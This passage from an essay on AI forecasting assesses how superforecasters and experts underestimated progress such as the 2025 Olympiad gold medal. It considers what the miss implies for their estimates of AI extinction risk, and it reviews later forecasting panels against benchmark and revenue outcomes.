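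Forecasters who did take Minerva into account could do well. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community each forecast accuracy on the MATH benchmark for June 2023. The result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He concluded that the experts had done "pretty well" in the second year, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is too sweeping when it cites his contest as showing that experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress.

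A few people had information that wasn't public. One participant in both Hypermind and the tournament commented on Steinhardt's review that they had declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's result months before its release. This was honourable, but it kept a well-informed forecast out of the combined forecast.

The MATH results still left a large gap, because MATH requires short answers and the Olympiad requires proofs. The poor USAMO scores in spring 2025 show that language models could be good at short-answer problems but bad at proofs. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning closed the gap. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so nobody in the tournament could have cited it. Even in July 2025, Burnham doubted that such training would soon carry over to hard proofs.

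Shortly before the contest, Christiano attributed his error partly to his own judgement. In 2021 he had first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs, without any new evidence about AI. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that wanting to stay consistent had then kept his final estimate too low. But he thought the larger cause was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

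The arrival of reasoning models only partly excuses the superforecasters' miss, because a forecaster doesn't have to name the winning method in advance. For example, in his successful MATH forecast, Steinhardt listed several possible sources of improvement and thought they might add 14 points in total. The real gain was 18 points, partly from more training data, which he had forgotten to include. His range was wide enough to allow for the mistake.

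A second route to gold was already visible in 2022. Christiano thought that a conventional theorem prover, good at geometry and other mechanical problems, could win in a lucky year, and he later estimated that such a system would be good enough in 10–20% of years. A forecaster who saw an even chance of someone building one in time for just one Olympiad would put the probability of gold by this route alone at 5–10%. DeepMind came within a point of gold in 2024 with roughly this kind of system. The superforecasters' 2.3% was their forecast for all routes combined, including language models and methods nobody had yet thought of.

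## What did people conclude from the miss, and were they right?

In July 2025, people argued about the result on X and on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about advanced AI. They compared it with prediction markets and their own expectations, since FRI had not yet scored the tournament's forecasts. When FRI published its comparison of the forecasts with the result in September, it drew little public response.

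### July: how surprising was it?

Noam Brown of OpenAI called the gold a milestone "that many considered years away" and said it had surprised many researchers inside the company. His colleague Alexander Wei admitted that one of his own forecasts had been too low. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Google's Minerva passed that score in the summer of 2022.

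Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the medal surprising but not in itself a big deal. He was more alarmed that general language models had won it without tools. Wei had ranked mathematical tests by how long a problem takes the best human solvers: about a minute for MATH, ten minutes for AIME (an American contest with whole-number answers) and 100 minutes for the Olympiad. Mowshowitz saw no reason for progress to stop at 100 minutes.

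Others were not surprised. Elon Musk called the medal "already borderline trivial for AI", although Grok 4, his company's public model, had scored 11.9% on the same exam. On LessWrong, Cole Wyeth wrote that the medal was "obviously going to happen" and should not have changed the views of people who followed the field. Garrett Baker replied that expecting something eventually is different from expecting it now and from a particular company. Baker had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would win gold first. Wyeth conceded many people had not expected gold within months, but said the date had never mattered much to Wyeth's own view of AI.

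Wyeth's claim holds only for people who had already given gold a high probability. Manifold traders once put it at 85%, which would make the result worth about 0.2 bits of surprise, compared with 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. But plenty of people who were paying attention gave gold much lower odds, including the traders who had the market at 45% three days before the contest. And the tournament's question was about the date, which Wyeth set aside.

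Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's post-contest review that the medal showed little new ability. Google had announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem with a difficulty rating of 30, and the five problems that the systems solved at the Olympiad were all rated 25 or lower. Only a problem harder than those five but easier than the very hard problem 6 could have shown something new, and the exam had none.

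Burnham thought problem 1 might be the most interesting, although it was the easiest for humans. It concerns lines that cover a triangular array of dots, and asks how many of those lines can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. A person can see that if the triangle has at least four dots on each side, one of the lines must cover a whole side, and that removing this line leaves a smaller triangle. Evan Chen explains this step in one sentence of his solution. Both AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra, which Burnham attributed to weak spatial intuition.

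He did credit the systems with reliability, because they had one submission per problem and made no logical error in five proofs. Reliability matters for a medal. A system that solves each of five problems 80% of the time, independently, will solve all five in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of attempts. At 95% per problem, it will solve all five in 77% of attempts. A system can therefore go from usually missing gold to usually winning it without learning to solve any new kind of problem.

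Burnham's argument is persuasive for someone who had followed AI mathematics closely up to July 2025, but it does not excuse the 2022 forecasters. If AI already had the ability in May 2025, the ability arrived even earlier than the medal.

### Would it carry over to research?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that a machine able to solve Olympiad problems would be useful to researchers. When he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. He called it "a big open question" whether AI could get from school techniques to problems that require a deep understanding of modern ideas.

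Daniel Litt, another mathematician, called the result immensely impressive but pointed out that contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, while good research takes months or years. One of his recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles. He thought it possible that some would be overcome soon, and likely that many or all would be overcome within his career.

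A commenter on LessWrong questioned OpenAI's claim to have made progress on tasks that are hard to verify. The commenter argued that because computers can check formal proofs, training might exploit that underlying structure and then fail on tasks that lack it. Another commenter replied that OpenAI probably meant only that proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026. By October, fifteen months after the July 2025 results, he reports, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem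 like the Millennium Prize one was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he shared Buzzard's suspicion that there was a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

Buzzard may still have been right about the systems of July 2025, because the models that solved the research problems came later. But anyone who expected a long delay because of his doubt was wrong.

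### September: the comparison with the tournament

FRI announced its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post drew no comments. Press coverage included the Vox column *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued "They were all wrong." The column opened with two well-informed observers, the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently changed their minds about the pace of AI in opposite directions. The columnist hoped the tournament could help an outsider decide whom to believe. When FRI later cited its September paper as evidence that experts underestimate AI, it named the three benchmarks and left out the Olympiad.

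The strongest conclusion someone might draw from the comparison is that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI should perhaps now count for less. They were further off than the experts on all four AI questions that have resolved. On extinction risk, the tournament's main subject, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%.

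This argument has some merit, because the superforecasters' low estimate depended partly on their expectation that AI would advance slowly. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They also underestimated spending. The cost of the largest AI training run had passed their forecast for 2024 well before the Olympiad result. If they consistently underestimated how fast AI would advance, they probably also underestimated how soon the dangers that depend on it would arrive.

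But this makes only a limited difference, judging by the tournament's own numbers. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from 0.38%, which puts it above about 1.5%. If the increase was only slightly more than fourfold, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still give about half the experts' estimate of 3%.

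The Olympiad alone justifies a much smaller change. In 2022 Paul Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, or by somewhat less if AI won without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Doubling the odds in the superforecasters' forecast of AGI by 2070 would raise it from 13% to about 23%.

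If the risk of extinction is 1.5% given AGI by 2070, an overall risk of 0.38% implies a risk of about 0.2% without it. With a 23% chance of AGI by then, the overall risk becomes 0.23 × 1.5% + 0.77 × 0.2% ≈ 0.5%. This calculation is rough, because group medians may not be consistent with each other the way one person's probabilities should be, and because the superforecasters had more reason than Christiano to be surprised. Still, an early gold medal would not by itself raise the estimate from 0.38% to 3%.

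The rest of the gap is about what happens once such AI exists, including whether people could keep control of it. One commenter on the tournament argued that superforecasters might judge this better, because AI researchers know about software and not about how states handle threats. But not all good forecasters give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. Takeover is broader than extinction, but 25% is still far above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

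### The other resolved questions

The case for trusting the experts more is also weaker when questions outside AI are included. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

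On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were right only about AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, and not only superior knowledge.

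The tournament's participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change algorithm would have failed completely on the Olympiad, because it would have predicted that AI still would not win gold. A good overall score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of who would notice an abrupt change coming.

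The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but they did not outperform the trend. Taking a median reduces errors that point in different directions, but it could not correct the AI forecasts because both groups had erred in the same direction.

FRI also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their views about long-run risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

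Neither people who fear AI nor sceptics can use this result to claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with them. The result also weakens an earlier argument for the low estimates. The participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers had given the lowest estimates of AI risk, which suggested that they might also be the most accurate about the world. That pattern did not appear when FRI scored forecasts against real outcomes.

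It also does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. A score on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes correlations with skill look weaker than they are. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so FRI could easily have missed a correlation that small. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, which could hide a connection specific to AI.

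The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Have AI forecasts improved?

Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people and found that their forecasts, made around the start of 2025, did well on that year's benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But the sample was unusual, because most people came to the survey through a newsletter about AI or the organisers' posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, those who expected this sooner were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

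They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. But many respondents assumed growth of threefold at most, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct base of about $6.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

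FRI now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. For LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that this meant five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The test is small, but the model reached the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

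Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less, but the median respondent to the earlier survey had expected a higher score a year sooner. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Reviewing the past 18 months of forecasts, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had done somewhat better, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He blamed his own early misses on uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

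Forecasts of fast progress have not always been right either. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated that the quantities it forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

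The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares panellists' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 with their ratings nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did, the reverse of 2022. For example, they expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

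Even their new forecasts may be too slow. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.5 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.
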